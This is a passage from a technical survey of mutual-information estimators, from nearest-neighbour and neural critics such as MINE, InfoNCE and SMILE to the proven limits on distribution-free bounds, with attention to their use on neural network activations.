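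The estimator underestimates strong dependence because it assumes that the density is constant around each point. Suppose X is uniform between 0 and 1 and Y is X plus a little noise. The points lie in a narrow strip along a diagonal, so a square around one of them is mostly empty. The estimator spreads the probability over the whole square, which makes the density look too low and the joint entropy too high. Once the strip is thinner than the typical gap between neighbours, further thinning barely changes the counts, even though the true mutual information keeps rising.

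With 50,000 images and k = 3, the ceiling on the estimate is 13.8 bits. A layer that preserves every pixel of a photograph shares far more information than that with its input, but the estimator could not distinguish it from a layer that keeps 20 bits.

Gao and colleagues' correction measures how empty each neighbourhood is. They run a principal component analysis on the k neighbours, which finds the directions along which the points spread, and fit a rotated rectangle to them. If the original rectangle has volume V(i) and the rotated one V̄(i), the corrected estimate is

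Î_corrected = Î − (1/N) Σ log(V̄(i)/V(i))

When the points lie along a line, V̄ is smaller than V, so the correction raises the estimate, and the sample size no longer limits the estimate. But a few points from a uniform density will also fit into a smaller rotated rectangle by chance. The correction therefore applies only when V̄/V falls below a threshold. Gao and colleagues set this threshold by simulation so that uniform data would trigger the correction about 0.5% of the time.

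For a linear relationship in five dimensions, the corrected estimator reached the true value with 100 samples, while the uncorrected one had not converged at 100,000. The corrected estimator converged much more slowly for a quadratic relationship in five dimensions, because the correction assumes that the data are locally linear. A follow-up, *Estimating Mutual Information by Local Gaussian Approximation* (2015), criticises the method for using a heuristic threshold and having no theoretical guarantee. The method also needs k to be at least the total number of coordinates, because k neighbours span at most k directions and the rotated box would otherwise have zero volume. With 500 coordinates, each neighbourhood would need at least 500 points and would hardly be local.

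### Bias below the ceiling

An estimate safely below the ceiling can still be badly wrong. Gorle and Weissman (2026), in *A Poisson Transition and Bias Law for KSG Mutual-Information Estimation*, work out by how much for one family of distributions, in which X is a Gaussian vector with p coordinates and Y is a slightly noisy copy. (KSG is the common abbreviation for the estimator of Kraskov and colleagues.) The true mutual information I is known exactly here, and the error depends on

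u = N e^(−I)

which compares the width of the noise with the spacing between sample points. They prove that if N grows and the noise shrinks so that u stays fixed, the random error vanishes but the bias settles at a constant that need not be zero.

Their simulations with N = 8,000, k = 5 and u = 10 put the true value at 9.64 bits, 0.86 bits below the ceiling.

| Coordinates in each variable | Average error (bits) | Points at their maximum contribution |
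|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.41 | 4.7% |
| 2 | −1.05 | 1.2% |
| 4 | −2.40 | 0.03% |

With four coordinates, the estimator underestimates the mutual information by a quarter, and the share of points at their maximum barely indicates this. Gorle and Weissman use that share to estimate u and subtract the predicted bias. This correction reduced the error in their experiments, but the prediction holds only for their Gaussian model, and u is hard to recover when few points are at the maximum. Applying the correction to activations would require some evidence that they behave like a noisy Gaussian copy.

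### Checking an estimate against itself

No formula gives the bias for arbitrary data, so Holmes and Nemenman (2019), in *Estimation of mutual information for real-valued data*, look for signs of it in the sample. They first replace each coordinate's values by their ranks and map the ranks onto a normal distribution, which leaves the true mutual information unchanged. On a skewed (log-normal) example with a true value of 0.32 bits, the original estimates were far too low for every k they tested, even with 10,000 samples. After the transformation, the estimates were correct for every k tested.

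They then obtain error bars by splitting the data into non-overlapping parts and computing the estimate on each. The variance across the parts should be inversely proportional to the sample size, so they can extrapolate it to the full sample. Bootstrapping, the more common method, draws new samples from the data with replacement. It fails badly here because the duplicated points look like very fine structure. For 200 samples from a Gaussian pair whose true mutual information was again 0.32 bits, bootstrapping gave 1.32 ± 0.21 bits.

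The same splits also reveal bias. If the estimate drifts by more than the error bars as the parts get smaller, it depends on the sample size and is suspect. Holmes and Nemenman repeat this for several values of k and choose one with no drift and the smallest error bars. For 400 samples from the same Gaussian pair, the estimate was too low at k = 20, so noisy at k = 1 that it was sometimes negative, and good at k = 4. Holmes and Nemenman ask for stability over about a tenfold range of sample sizes. They advise against extrapolating the drift to infinite data because the form of this estimator's bias is unknown, although Strong and colleagues did so for estimates based on counts.

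The check should detect the failure in the last row of the table above. Cutting that sample to a tenth of its size would lower u from 10 to 1. Gorle and Weissman measured an error of −4.38 bits at u = 1, so the estimate should fall by about 2 bits.

Comparing estimates across subsample sizes would not catch dependence that is too fine for any of the subsamples to resolve. For example, if the range of X is divided into a million equal slices, and Y is low when X falls in an even slice and high when it falls in an odd one, the two variables share 1 bit. With a few thousand samples, neighbouring points would fall in unrelated slices, and the estimate would stay near zero at every subsample size.

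### Many coordinates, few dimensions

Abdelaleem and colleagues cite Holmes and Nemenman for the rule of thumb, mentioned earlier, that traditional methods are limited to about ten total dimensions, though Holmes and Nemenman's tests go up to six. The exact limit will depend on the data, but a simple calculation shows why it is near ten. If 10,000 points are spread evenly over a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, a smaller cube that holds one of them on average has sides of length (1/10,000)^(1/d). This is 1% of the range of each coordinate in two dimensions, 40% in ten, 63% in twenty and 91% in a hundred. The density will rarely be constant across a neighbourhood that spans 40% of the range of every coordinate.

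However, d in this calculation is the dimension of the region that the points occupy, not the number of recorded coordinates. The formula of Kraskov and colleagues doesn't contain d, because the terms with d cancel. If distance in each variable is the largest coordinate difference, copying every coordinate of X and Y fifty times changes neither the distances nor the estimate. Something similar holds when the data lie on a smooth curved surface, since a small enough piece of it is nearly flat. The sample then has to be dense on the surface, but not in the whole space.

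This helps only if the surface has few dimensions and the data stay close to it. Independent noise in hundreds of other coordinates would outweigh the distances along the surface, and the nearest neighbours would no longer be the informative ones. Abdelaleem and colleagues also tested data without such noise, which they made by taking ten hidden variables for X and ten correlated ones for Y and passing each set through a random neural network to produce 500 coordinates. They report that the traditional approach fails on these data while trained neural estimators recover the true value. The joint surface here has twenty dimensions, which is too many by the calculation above.

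When a nearest-neighbour estimate fails for this reason, Holmes and Nemenman suggest reducing the dimension of the data first. By the data processing inequality, a reliable estimate for the reduced variables is an approximate lower bound on the mutual information between the original variables.

Low-dimensional data can also cause problems. Suppose two noise-free networks receive the same inputs, which vary continuously along a few dimensions, and each network preserves all of that variation. Each set of activations then determines the other, so the joint points lie on a surface with no thickness and the true mutual information is infinite. The estimator still returns a finite number. Once the sample is dense enough for the surface to look flat locally, the typical counts stop changing as N grows, so the estimate increases by about 1 bit each time the sample doubles and mostly reflects how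 many inputs the experimenter used.

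## Estimates from trained neural networks: MINE, InfoNCE and their successors

A neural network can also estimate mutual information by learning to tell real pairs of values from random ones. Suppose x and y are the activations that two models compute for the same image. One can mix in pairs whose x and y come from different images and train a network to spot them. If it succeeds, X and Y must depend on each other, and the degree of success gives a bound on their mutual information. Researchers call such a network a critic. Nearest-neighbour distances treat every coordinate alike, whereas a critic can learn which combinations of coordinates matter. (Logarithms are again natural unless stated otherwise.)

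### The Donsker-Varadhan bound

Let P be the joint distribution of X and Y, and let Q be p(x)p(y), the distribution one gets by matching each x with a random y. The mutual information is then D(P‖Q). Let T(x,y) be any function that gives each pair a score. The mathematicians Monroe Donsker and Srinivasa Varadhan showed that

I(X;Y) ≥ E_P[T] − log E_Q[e^T]

where E_P is an average over real pairs and E_Q an average over random ones. To prove this, use the scores to turn Q into a new distribution, G = Q e^T / Z, where Z = E_Q[e^T] makes the probabilities add up to 1. Then T − log Z equals log(G/Q), and the right-hand side becomes

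E_P[log(G/Q)] = D(P‖Q) − D(P‖G)

The bound therefore falls short of the mutual information by exactly D(P‖G). This divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when G is the same as P, which requires

T(x,y) = log [p(x,y) / (p(x)p(y))] + constant

So the best critic is the log density ratio, which is the pointwise mutual information of each pair.

In the earlier table of dogs and a unit that fires, a crude critic could give a score of 1 to "dog" with "fires" and to "no dog" with "silent", and 0 to the other pairs. Three quarters of real pairs score 1, but only half of random pairs do. The bound is 0.75 − log((e + 1)/2) = 0.13 nats, or 0.19 bits. Setting each score to the pair's pointwise mutual information raises the bound to the true mutual information, 0.311 bits.

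### MINE

No choice of critic can push the bound above the true value, so one can look for a good critic by making the bound as large as possible. Belghazi, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *Mutual Information Neural Estimation*, do this with a neural network. Their method, MINE, repeats four steps:

1. Draw a batch of real pairs from the data.
2. Shuffle the y values within the batch, or draw new ones, so that x and y no longer correspond.
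3. Compute the average score of the real pairs, minus the log of the average of e^T over the shuffled pairs.
4. Adjust the network's weights in the direction that increases this difference.

The last step gives a biased gradient estimate. The gradient of log E_Q[e^T] is a ratio, E_Q[e^T ∇T] / E_Q[e^T], and a small batch estimates both averages from the same few pairs. The average of a ratio differs from the ratio of the averages, so the estimate is slightly wrong on average, and taking more training steps doesn't correct it. Belghazi and colleagues replace the denominator with a moving average over recent batches, which can make the bias arbitrarily small when the learning rate is small.

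For two correlated Gaussian variables, MINE and the nearest-neighbour estimator both nearly matched the true mutual information. For Gaussian vectors with twenty coordinates each, MINE was much more accurate. Belghazi and colleagues prove that, with a large enough network, MINE's estimate converges to the true value as the sample grows. Their theorem on sample size contains an error, however, and the number of samples it gives is too small.

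MINE's estimate is also not a true lower bound. It subtracts the log of a batch average, which is too low on average for the same reason the plug-in entropy is, and this pushes the estimate up. Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019) conclude in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* that the estimate is neither an upper nor a lower bound.

### Bounds from a decoder

An older bound, by Barber and Agakov, uses a decoder, meaning a model q(x|y) that predicts x from y:

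I(X;Y) ≥ H(X) + E_P[log q(x|y)]

The shortfall is the average divergence between the decoder's predictions and the true p(x|y). H(X) is usually unknown if X is an image, but easy to obtain if X is a class label. The bound is then the label's entropy minus the classifier's cross-entropy. Suppose a classifier gives a 90% chance of a dog when the unit fires and 40% when it is silent. Its cross-entropy is 0.74 bits. Subtracting this from the label's entropy of 1 bit gives a lower bound of 0.26 bits, compared with the true value of 0.311 bits.

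The cross-entropy of any classifier that predicts a human concept C from a model's activations T is an upper bound on H(C|T), so a single classifier with low cross-entropy supports the "useful" version of the natural abstraction hypothesis for that concept. A classifier with high cross-entropy is only weak evidence against it, because a better classifier may exist.

Supporting the compression claim requires an upper bound on I(X;T) instead. The same approach gives one as the average of log(p(t|x)/q(t)), where q(t) is any model of the activations' overall distribution. But this requires a formula for p(t|x), which exists when a network adds noise of a known form to the layer. A standard layer adds no noise, so its bound is infinite.

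Poole and colleagues show how the critic-based bounds follow from the decoder bound. They choose the decoder

q(x|y) = p(x) e^{f(x,y)} / Z(y), with Z(y) = E_{p(x)}[e^{f(x,y)}]

The unknown H(X) then cancels, which leaves E_P[f] − E[log Z(y)]. This expression still contains a separate logarithm for each y. Moving the average inside the logarithm gives the Donsker-Varadhan bound, which is looser. Alternatively, one can replace the logarithm with a straight line that lies above it, since log Z ≤ Z/a + log a − 1 for any positive a. Setting a = e gives the Nguyen-Wainwright-Jordan (NWJ) bound:

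I(X;Y) ≥ E_P[f] − E_Q[e^f] / e

For any given critic, this bound is no higher than the Donsker-Varadhan bound. But it doesn't take the logarithm of an average, so batch estimates of its value and gradient are unbiased. The best critic is the log density ratio plus 1.

If a is MINE's moving average, the gradient of this family of bounds is exactly MINE's repaired gradient. One can therefore train as MINE does and then report this valid lower bound instead.

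### InfoNCE and its ceiling

Van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, wanted to learn what two parts of a signal share without modelling every detail of either. An image may contain thousands of bits, while its class label among 1,024 categories has only 10. Their method, InfoNCE, gives the critic a multiple-choice question. For each y in a batch of B pairs, it has to pick out the x that belongs to it. The estimate is

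Î = (1/B) Σᵢ log [ e^{f(xᵢ,yᵢ)} / ((1/B) Σⱼ e^{f(xⱼ,yᵢ)}) ]

or log B minus the cross-entropy on the multiple-choice question.

This is also a Donsker-Varadhan bound, applied to y and a set of x values that contains the real x paired with y and B − 1 others drawn at random. The others carry no information about y, so the set has the same mutual information with y as the real x alone. The score T is the log of the ratio in square brackets. If y were unrelated to the entire set, the real x would be no different from the others, and the ratio would average exactly 1. The term log E_Q[e^T] is therefore zero, which leaves only the average score of real pairs. The original derivation used an approximation, and Poole and colleagues gave the first full proof.

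The numerator is one of the B terms in the sum below it, so the ratio can't exceed B and the estimate can't exceed log B. A batch of 128 gives at most 7 bits, however good the critic is. When Abdelaleem and colleagues raised the true mutual information past this limit, the InfoNCE estimate levelled off at about 7 bits. If a layer's information about the input fell from 12 bits to 8 during training, an estimate with batches of 128 could miss the change.

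Poole and colleagues note that the critic can be trained on small batches and that only the final evaluation needs a large one. To reach an estimate of 20 bits, that batch must have at least 2²⁰ pairs, about a million. A joint critic, which reads x and y together, would have to score about 10¹² combinations. A separable critic, which computes one vector for each x and one for each y and takes their inner product, needs only about two million passes through a network plus the inner products. In Poole and colleagues' tests, separable critics usually did worse than joint critics with the NWJ bound, while InfoNCE was less sensitive to the choice of critic.

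### Variance that grows exponentially

The Donsker-Varadhan and NWJ bounds have no such ceiling, but their average over shuffled pairs becomes unreliable when the mutual information is high. Let r = P/Q be the true density ratio, so that a perfect critic has no error of its own. The average of r over shuffled pairs is 1. Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, calculate its variance for a single pair:

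E_Q[r²] − 1 = E_P[r] − 1 ≥ e^{E_P[log r]} − 1 = e^I − 1

With N shuffled pairs, the variance of the average is at least (e^I − 1)/N.

For example, let X take 1,024 equally likely values and let Y be a copy of X, so that the true mutual information is 10 bits, or 6.93 nats. The ratio r is 1,024 for a matching pair and 0 for any other. A random pair matches once in 1,024 times, so about 94% of batches of 64 random pairs contain no match. The NWJ estimate for these batches is 7.93 nats, which is 1 nat too high. The other 6% usually contain a single match, which lowers the estimate to about −8 nats. The average over all batches is correct, but someone who ran the estimator five times would probably get 7.93 every time and take it for a precise answer. The Donsker-Varadhan estimate does worse, because it is infinite for any batch with no match.

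The table gives the minimum number of shuffled pairs needed for an estimate with a standard deviation of 0.1 nats using a perfect NWJ critic, and the smallest InfoNCE batch whose ceiling reaches the true mutual information.

| True mutual information | Shuffled pairs for NWJ | Batch for InfoNCE |
|---|---|---|
| 2 nats (2.9 bits) | 640 | 8 |
| 5 nats (7.2 bits) | 15,000 | 149 |
| 10 nats (14.4 bits) | 2.2 million | 22,000 |
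| 20 nats (28.9 bits) | 49 billion | 490 million |

Poole and colleagues built a family of bounds that runs from NWJ (α = 0) to InfoNCE (α = 1) and cannot exceed log(B/α), where B is the batch size. The best α depends on B and on the true mutual information, which is the quantity being estimated.

Song and Ermon instead limit how much any single shuffled pair can contribute. Their estimator, SMILE, is

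Î = E_P[T] − log E_Q[clip(e^T, e^−τ, e^τ)]

where clip replaces values outside the range from e^−τ to e^τ with the nearest end of it. The variance of the clipped average is then at most (e^τ − e^−τ)²/(4N), whatever the mutual information. (The formula in the paper lacks the square.) In exchange, SMILE is no longer a lower bound. If τ is 0, every clipped value is 1, its log is zero, and the estimate is simply the average score of real pairs. This is correct if T is the log density ratio, but adding 5 to every score would raise the estimate by 5. For this reason one shouldn't train a critic to maximise SMILE. Song and Ermon train theirs as an ordinary classifier of real and shuffled pairs, and use SMILE only to turn the scores into an estimate.

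They compared the estimators on Gaussian vectors with twenty coordinates, in batches of 64. They then cubed every coordinate of y, which leaves the true mutual information unchanged. These are the results at a true value of 8 nats.

| | Bias, Gaussian | Variance, Gaussian | Bias, cubed | Variance, cubed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoNCE | 4.00 | 0.01 | 4.20 | 0.01 |
| NWJ | 2.30 | 16.50 | 3.21 | 0.93 |
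| SMILE, τ = 1 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 1.64 | 0.20 |

SMILE has by far the best balance here, but its bias is nine times larger after a recoding that should make no difference. The ranking also depends on the data. *A Benchmark Suite for Evaluating Neural Mutual Information Estimators on Unstructured Datasets* (2024) found that NWJ and MINE beat SMILE on images with high mutual information.

Song and Ermon also tested the estimators on photographs and handwritten digits, where the true mutual information is unknown, by checking whether the estimates had properties that mutual information must have. For example, two independent copies of a pair (X, Y) have twice the mutual information of one. They took X to be an image and Y its top few rows, then repeated the test with two unrelated images at once. As the number of visible rows grew, the InfoNCE, MINE and SMILE estimates for two images approached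 those for one, when they should have been twice as large. For InfoNCE, the ceiling is an obvious explanation. The failure suggests that the ratio between two layers' estimates is unreliable when both are high.

### Scores on the training samples

All of these bounds assume that the pairs used to evaluate a critic are independent of those used to train it. Suppose a sample has N pairs, with no repeated values of x or y, and a critic memorises it, giving a score T of c to each of the N real pairs and 0 to every other combination. The average score of the real pairs is then c. Real pairs make up 1/N of the N² possible combinations, so the log of the average of e^T is log(1 + (e^c − 1)/N), which is close to c − log N when c is large. The Donsker-Varadhan estimate is therefore close to log N, whatever the data. With 1,000 samples of two independent variables, the estimate is about 6.9 nats, or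 10 bits, although the true mutual information is zero.

Counting with bins that are too fine gives the same answer for the same reason. If the shuffled pairs include none of the real ones, the estimate has no upper limit, because c can grow while the other term stays at zero.

MINE is open to this problem because Belghazi and colleagues define it as the highest value the network can reach on the same samples used to compute the averages. The remedy is to train the critic on one part of the data and evaluate it on another. The memorising critic would then give every new pair a score of 0, so the estimate would be 0. For NWJ and InfoNCE, the estimate on new pairs is on average no higher than the true value, so overfitting makes it too low rather than too high. MINE can still come out too high because of the logarithm. If the second part is also used to decide when to stop training, the final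 estimate needs a third part, since picking the moment with the highest score favours lucky fluctuations.

Many published tests avoid overfitting by drawing a fresh batch from a known distribution at every training step. Poole and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis assumes unlimited data and no overfitting. Abdelaleem and colleagues argue that such tests are too optimistic, because real datasets often have no more samples than coordinates.

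### Methods that model the densities

The exponential variance comes from averaging over shuffled pairs, so several later methods avoid that average. One option is to fit separate models to p(x,y), p(x) and p(y), then average log[p(x,y)/(p(x)p(y))] over real pairs. Song and Ermon tried this with normalising flows, invertible networks that give an exact density for every point. On the Gaussian vectors with a true value of 8 nats, the bias was 0.14 and the variance 0.16, the lowest combined error of any method they tested. On the cubed version, the bias was 2.93. The estimate is neither an upper nor a lower bound, because errors in the three models can push it up or down.

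For variables with few dimensions, a simpler density model may be enough. Piras, Peiris and colleagues (2023), in *A robust estimator of mutual information for deep learning interpretability*, fit a mixture of Gaussians and compute the mutual information from it. They repeat the fit on resampled data to get error bars. With 200 samples of two scalar variables, MINE was slower than this method and its estimates varied more.

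Another method trains one flow on X and another on Y until the recoded pair is jointly Gaussian. Invertible recoding leaves mutual information unchanged, so the mutual information of the original pair is −½ Σ log(1 − ρᵢ²), where the ρᵢ are the correlations between matched directions in the two sets of recoded variables (their canonical correlations). Some pairs can't be made jointly Gaussian this way. If X is a Gaussian number and Y is the same number with a random sign, their correlation is zero, and no smooth invertible recoding that keeps each of them Gaussian will change that. The formula then gives zero mutual information, even though Y reveals X up to its sign. Abdelaleem and colleagues add that an invertible map can't reduce the number of coordinates, so this method needs as many samples as working in the full space.

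MINDE uses diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from data. In doing so, they learn the score at each noise level, which is the direction in which the density of the noisy data rises fastest. (This is unrelated to a critic's scores.) The divergence between two distributions is a weighted sum, over all noise levels, of the average squared difference between their scores. To estimate mutual information, MINDE compares the score of x alone with the score of x given y, or the joint score with the separate scores of x and y. If X and Y are independent, the compared scores are identical and the estimate should be zero, but because the differences are squared, any mismatch between the learned scores makes it positive. MINDE also needs enough data and computing time to train full diffusion models.

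f-DIME keeps the critic but, like SMILE, separates training from evaluation. It trains the critic with one of the variational bounds, converts the output into a density ratio, and averages the log of this ratio over real pairs only. This amounts to SMILE's evaluation step with τ = 0. The variance no longer grows exponentially through the shuffled average, but nothing corrects a critic whose ratio is wrong. In Abdelaleem and colleagues' tests, these newer methods failed or became unreliable when there were no more samples than coordinates, and none of them signals when this happens.

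### Pretrained estimators

All the methods so far train a new network for each dataset. Hu, Kang and colleagues (2024) instead train one network, InfoNet, in advance on many artificial distributions, which are mixtures of up to 20 Gaussians. The network takes a sample of two scalar variables, each first transformed to the range from 0 to 1, and outputs a table of critic values with one entry for each small square of the range. They train it to increase the Donsker-Varadhan value of these tables, averaged over many distributions. For a new sample, one reads the critic's scores from the table and computes the bound without further training. With 2,000 pairs this took 0.011 seconds, compared with 3.9 seconds for the longest-running version of MINE they timed.

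When X and Y are vectors, Hu and colleagues project each onto single random directions, estimate the mutual information between the projections and average the results. By the data processing inequality, no pair of projections can have more mutual information than the full vectors, and most may have far less. If the dependence lies in a few directions out of hundreds, the average will be close to zero even when the vectors share many bits.

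*MIST* (Gritsai, Richards and colleagues, 2025) also drops the critic. Gritsai and colleagues generated 625,000 artificial datasets with known mutual information by applying invertible transformations to simple distributions, then trained a network to predict the mutual information from the samples. Each dataset had 10 to 500 pairs, and the variables had 2 to 32 dimensions. Training took less than four hours on a single graphics processor. On average, MIST's squared error was about a tenth of the nearest-neighbour estimator's on the kinds of distribution in its training data, and about a fifth on other kinds from the same generator.

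Because MIST minimises squared error, its ideal output is the average mutual information of the training distributions that could have produced the sample, weighted by their probability given the sample. The choice of training distributions therefore works like a Bayesian prior. When a sample is too small to determine the mutual information, the estimate reflects what was common in training. A second version predicts quantiles instead of a single value, so the same network also gives an interval. These intervals were almost perfectly calibrated on the kinds of distribution seen in training and somewhat less so on others.

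MIST provides no bound and no proof that it converges to the true value. It approximately passed Song and Ermon's test for independent variables but failed their data-processing and doubling tests. It was also inaccurate on unfamiliar distributions with more dimensions than it had seen in training. A typical layer has hundreds of coordinates, so its activations would have to be compressed before using MIST, and they might still look nothing like the artificial training data. Gritsai and colleagues provide a measure of how far a new sample lies from the training distributions, which can at least reveal the worst mismatches.

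## What no estimator can guarantee

Several of the estimators described so far cannot return values much above log N, where N is the number of samples or the batch size. NWJ has no such ceiling, but its variance grows exponentially with the mutual information. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2020) proved that no estimator can avoid both problems if its estimate has to come with a guarantee.

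### The ceiling on lower bounds

Let B be any rule that turns N samples of (X, Y) into a number. B is a distribution-free lower bound with 99% confidence if, whatever distribution produced the samples, B is at most I(X;Y) with probability at least 0.99. The theorem is that for any such B, any N ≥ 50 and any distribution of the samples,

B ≤ 2 ln N + 5 nats, with probability at least 0.96

The true mutual information does not appear in this formula, so even if two variables share a thousand bits, B will exceed the ceiling at most 4% of the time.

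| Samples | Ceiling (nats) | Ceiling (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 18.8 | 27.1 |
| 50,000 | 26.6 | 38.4 |
| 1 million | 32.6 | 47.1 |
| 1 billion | 46.4 | 67.0 |
| 100 trillion (10¹⁴) | 69.5 | 100.2 |

Each further bit multiplies the required number of samples by √2, so certifying 1,000 bits would take about 10¹⁴⁹.

The guarantee has to hold for almost every sample. NWJ's guarantee is weaker because only the average of its estimates over many samples stays below the true mutual information, and most single estimates can be too high.

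### First proof: mixing in one part in N

McAllester and Stratos start with the Kullback-Leibler divergence D(P‖Q), which equals mutual information when P is the distribution of real pairs and Q is the distribution of shuffled pairs. Even someone who knows P exactly cannot use N samples from Q to certify a divergence of more than ln N nats.

Samples can miss rare events. An event with probability 1/N is absent from N samples with probability (1 − 1/N)^N, which is at least 1/4 for N ≥ 2. If the critic T in the Donsker-Varadhan bound gives scores from 0 to F, the largest possible estimate is F, which occurs when every real pair in the sample scores F and every shuffled pair scores 0. But one in N shuffled pairs in the population could score F without any of them appearing in the sample. E_Q[e^T] would then be at least e^F/N, and the population value of the bound would be at most F − ln(e^F/N)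 = ln N.

The formal proof applies to every possible rule, not only to critics:

1. Define a new distribution Q̃ = (1 − 1/N) Q + (1/N) P.
2. Q̃ is at least P/N everywhere, so log(P/Q̃) never exceeds ln N, and neither does its average, D(P‖Q̃).
3. To draw from Q̃, toss a coin that lands heads with probability 1/N. On heads draw from P, and on tails draw from Q. With probability at least 1/4, all N tosses are tails, and the sample is then distributed exactly like N draws from Q.
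4. A lower bound that fails with probability at most δ must stay at or below ln N on samples from Q̃, except with probability δ. If it exceeded ln N on samples from Q with probability greater than 4δ, it would exceed ln N on samples from Q̃ with probability greater than ¼ × 4δ = δ, which contradicts the guarantee.

With a million samples from Q, the limit is 13.8 nats, or 19.9 bits.

*Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (Ozair, Lynch and colleagues, 2019) restates this result for the case where both P and Q are known only from samples, and concludes that certifying a mutual information of I nats takes about e^I samples. That is correct for independent shuffled pairs but too pessimistic for mutual information in general, because N samples of (X, Y) can be recombined into about N² pairs. The ceiling of 2 ln N + 5 corresponds to about e^(I/2) samples.

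### Second proof: replacing the unseen tail

McAllester and Stratos call the setting of the first proof "arguably awkward" because it assumes full knowledge of the joint distribution but only samples from the product. Their main theorem uses entropy instead. For discrete variables, I(X;Y) is at most H(X), so a guaranteed lower bound on mutual information is also a guaranteed lower bound on entropy. Continuous variables reduce to this case because their mutual information is the limit of the values from finer and finer binnings.

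Take a distribution p with a very large number of possible values, listed from most to least probable. Choose a constant k and build a substitute p̃ as follows:

- Keep the kN² most probable values with their probabilities unchanged.
- Add up the probability of all the other values, and spread it evenly over the next kN² values on the list.
- Give every remaining value a probability of zero.

The substitute has at most 2kN² values, so its entropy is at most ln(2kN²). Under both p and p̃, each value outside the kN² most probable has a probability of at most 1/(kN²). N samples form fewer than N²/2 pairs, so the chance that any of these rarer values occurs twice is at most about 1/(2k). When none does, each pattern of counts has the same probability under p and p̃, because every repeated value comes from the part the two distributions share.

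A rule based on counts therefore behaves almost identically on samples from p and p̃. Its guarantee means that its output on samples from p̃ is at most ln(2kN²), except with probability δ. The same bound then holds on samples from p, except with probability δ + 1.01/k. With δ = 0.01 and k = 34, this probability is 4% and the bound is 2 ln N + ln 68, or 2 ln N + 4.2. The theorem rounds the 4.2 up to 5.

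For example, suppose X is a string of 100 fair coin tosses, and someone has 1,000 samples. With k = 34, nearly all of the substitute's probability lies on 34 million strings, so its entropy is about 25 bits instead of 100. A thousand draws from the substitute contain a repeat only about 1.5% of the time. Otherwise, both distributions produce a thousand different strings, and nobody can tell from the counts whether the entropy is 25 bits or 100.

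The theorem is stated for any rule, but this proof covers only rules that use the counts and ignore the values. Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, state that restriction explicitly when they extend the result. A different substitute removes the restriction. It is made by drawing M values from p and then sampling from those M values with equal probability, so its entropy is at most ln M. N samples from this substitute are distributed like N samples from p, except when two draws pick the same one of the M values. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) shows for this construction that the chance of such a duplicate bounds the difference between the two distributions. Here that chance is at most N²/(2M), which is 3% when M = N²/0.06. The guarantee allows another 1%, so any rule exceeds 2 ln N + 2.9 nats with probability at most 4%.

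For entropy, an achievable lower bound is not far below the ceiling. Strong and colleagues used the bound −log P_c on spike trains, where P_c is the probability that two random samples match. If N samples contain no repeats, P_c is at most about 44/N² with 99% confidence, so the entropy is at least about 2 ln N − 3.8 nats. For a million samples, this is 34 bits, compared with the ceiling of 47.

### The error in MINE's theorem

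These results contradict the theorem on sample size that Belghazi and colleagues published for MINE. It gives a number of samples n that should be enough to bring MINE within ε of the best value its network could reach with unlimited data, with probability 1 − δ:

n ≥ 2F² (d log(16KL√d/ε) + 2dF + log(2/δ)) / ε²

Here F is the largest absolute score the critic can give, d is the number of weights in the network, K limits the size of the weights, and L limits how quickly the scores change with them. The best critic's scores average I over real pairs, so F must be at least about I. According to the formula, the number of samples needed would then grow roughly as I³. Subtracting ε from MINE's estimate would give a distribution-free lower bound far above the ceiling.

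The mistake is in how the proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of n independent values is likely to be from its expectation. The number of samples the inequality requires grows with the square of the range of the values. MINE uses two averages, one of T and one of e^T, and McAllester and Stratos point out that the proof uses the range of T for both. If F is 10, T spans 20 units but e^T spans about 22,000, so the inequality requires over a million times as many samples for the second average as for the first.

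The last step of the proof also omits a factor of e^F from the final bound. MINE takes the logarithm of the average of e^T, and an earlier line of the proof shows that this can multiply the error by up to e^F. With the corrections, the number of samples that the proof requires grows exponentially with F. The separate theorem that MINE converges to the true value is unaffected, because it doesn't specify how quickly.

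### No upper bound for continuous variables

Distribution-free lower bounds can still certify a few dozen bits, but for continuous variables, distribution-free upper bounds can't certify anything. The trick of sampling from M fixed points proves the claim about upper bounds.

Suppose neither X nor Y has an atom (a single value with positive probability). Draw M pairs (x, y) from their joint distribution, and let a new distribution pick one of these pairs uniformly at random. No value of x or y appears in more than one pair, so x determines y, and the mutual information is exactly ln M. As before, N samples from the new distribution are indistinguishable from N samples from the original unless one of the M pairs comes up twice, which happens with probability at most N²/(2M).

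Let U be an upper bound that holds with 99% confidence for every distribution. On samples from the M pairs, U must be at least ln M with probability at least 0.99. On samples from the original distribution, U must therefore be at least ln M with probability at least 0.99 − N²/(2M). M can be arbitrarily large, so U must be infinite at least 99% of the time, even if X and Y are independent.

For example, with 10,000 samples of two independent continuous variables and M = 10²⁰, the substitute has 66 bits of mutual information, and the chance of a repeated pair is about 5 in 10¹³. No analysis of the samples could reliably distinguish 0 bits from 66. Requiring U to hold only for distributions that have a density would not help, since one could spread each of the M points over a tiny square.

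*Are all models wrong?* (2025), a paper on the limits of testing models without assumptions, calls this kind of argument "sample–resample". *Distribution-free certificate of similarity between distributions with blurred total variation distance* (2026) uses it to prove a closely related result about total variation distance, which measures how much two distributions differ on a scale from 0 to 1. If the distributions share no atoms, any distribution-free upper confidence bound on this distance has to be the trivial value 1.

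Distributions on M points also occur in practice, for example when a researcher draws inputs uniformly from a fixed set of 50,000 different images. If a layer gives each image its own activations, the mutual information between image and layer is exactly log₂ 50,000, or about 15.6 bits, whatever else the layer computes. An estimate of it gives no information about images outside the set.

The argument works even if only one of the variables is continuous. Let T be a layer's activations and Y a class label. Among M sampled pairs, each activation vector appears with only one label, so T determines Y, and the mutual information equals the full entropy of the label. Without further assumptions, we therefore cannot certify from any sample that a layer has lost information about the label or about its input.

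### Conditional independence

Mediation, one of the two conditions for a natural latent, requires conditional independence. Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, proved that no assumption-free test can detect violations of such a condition better than chance when the latent is continuous. If a test of whether X and Y are independent given a continuous Z raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time, whatever the distribution, then it also detects dependence at most 5% of the time, which is no better than ignoring the data and rejecting at random 5% of the time.

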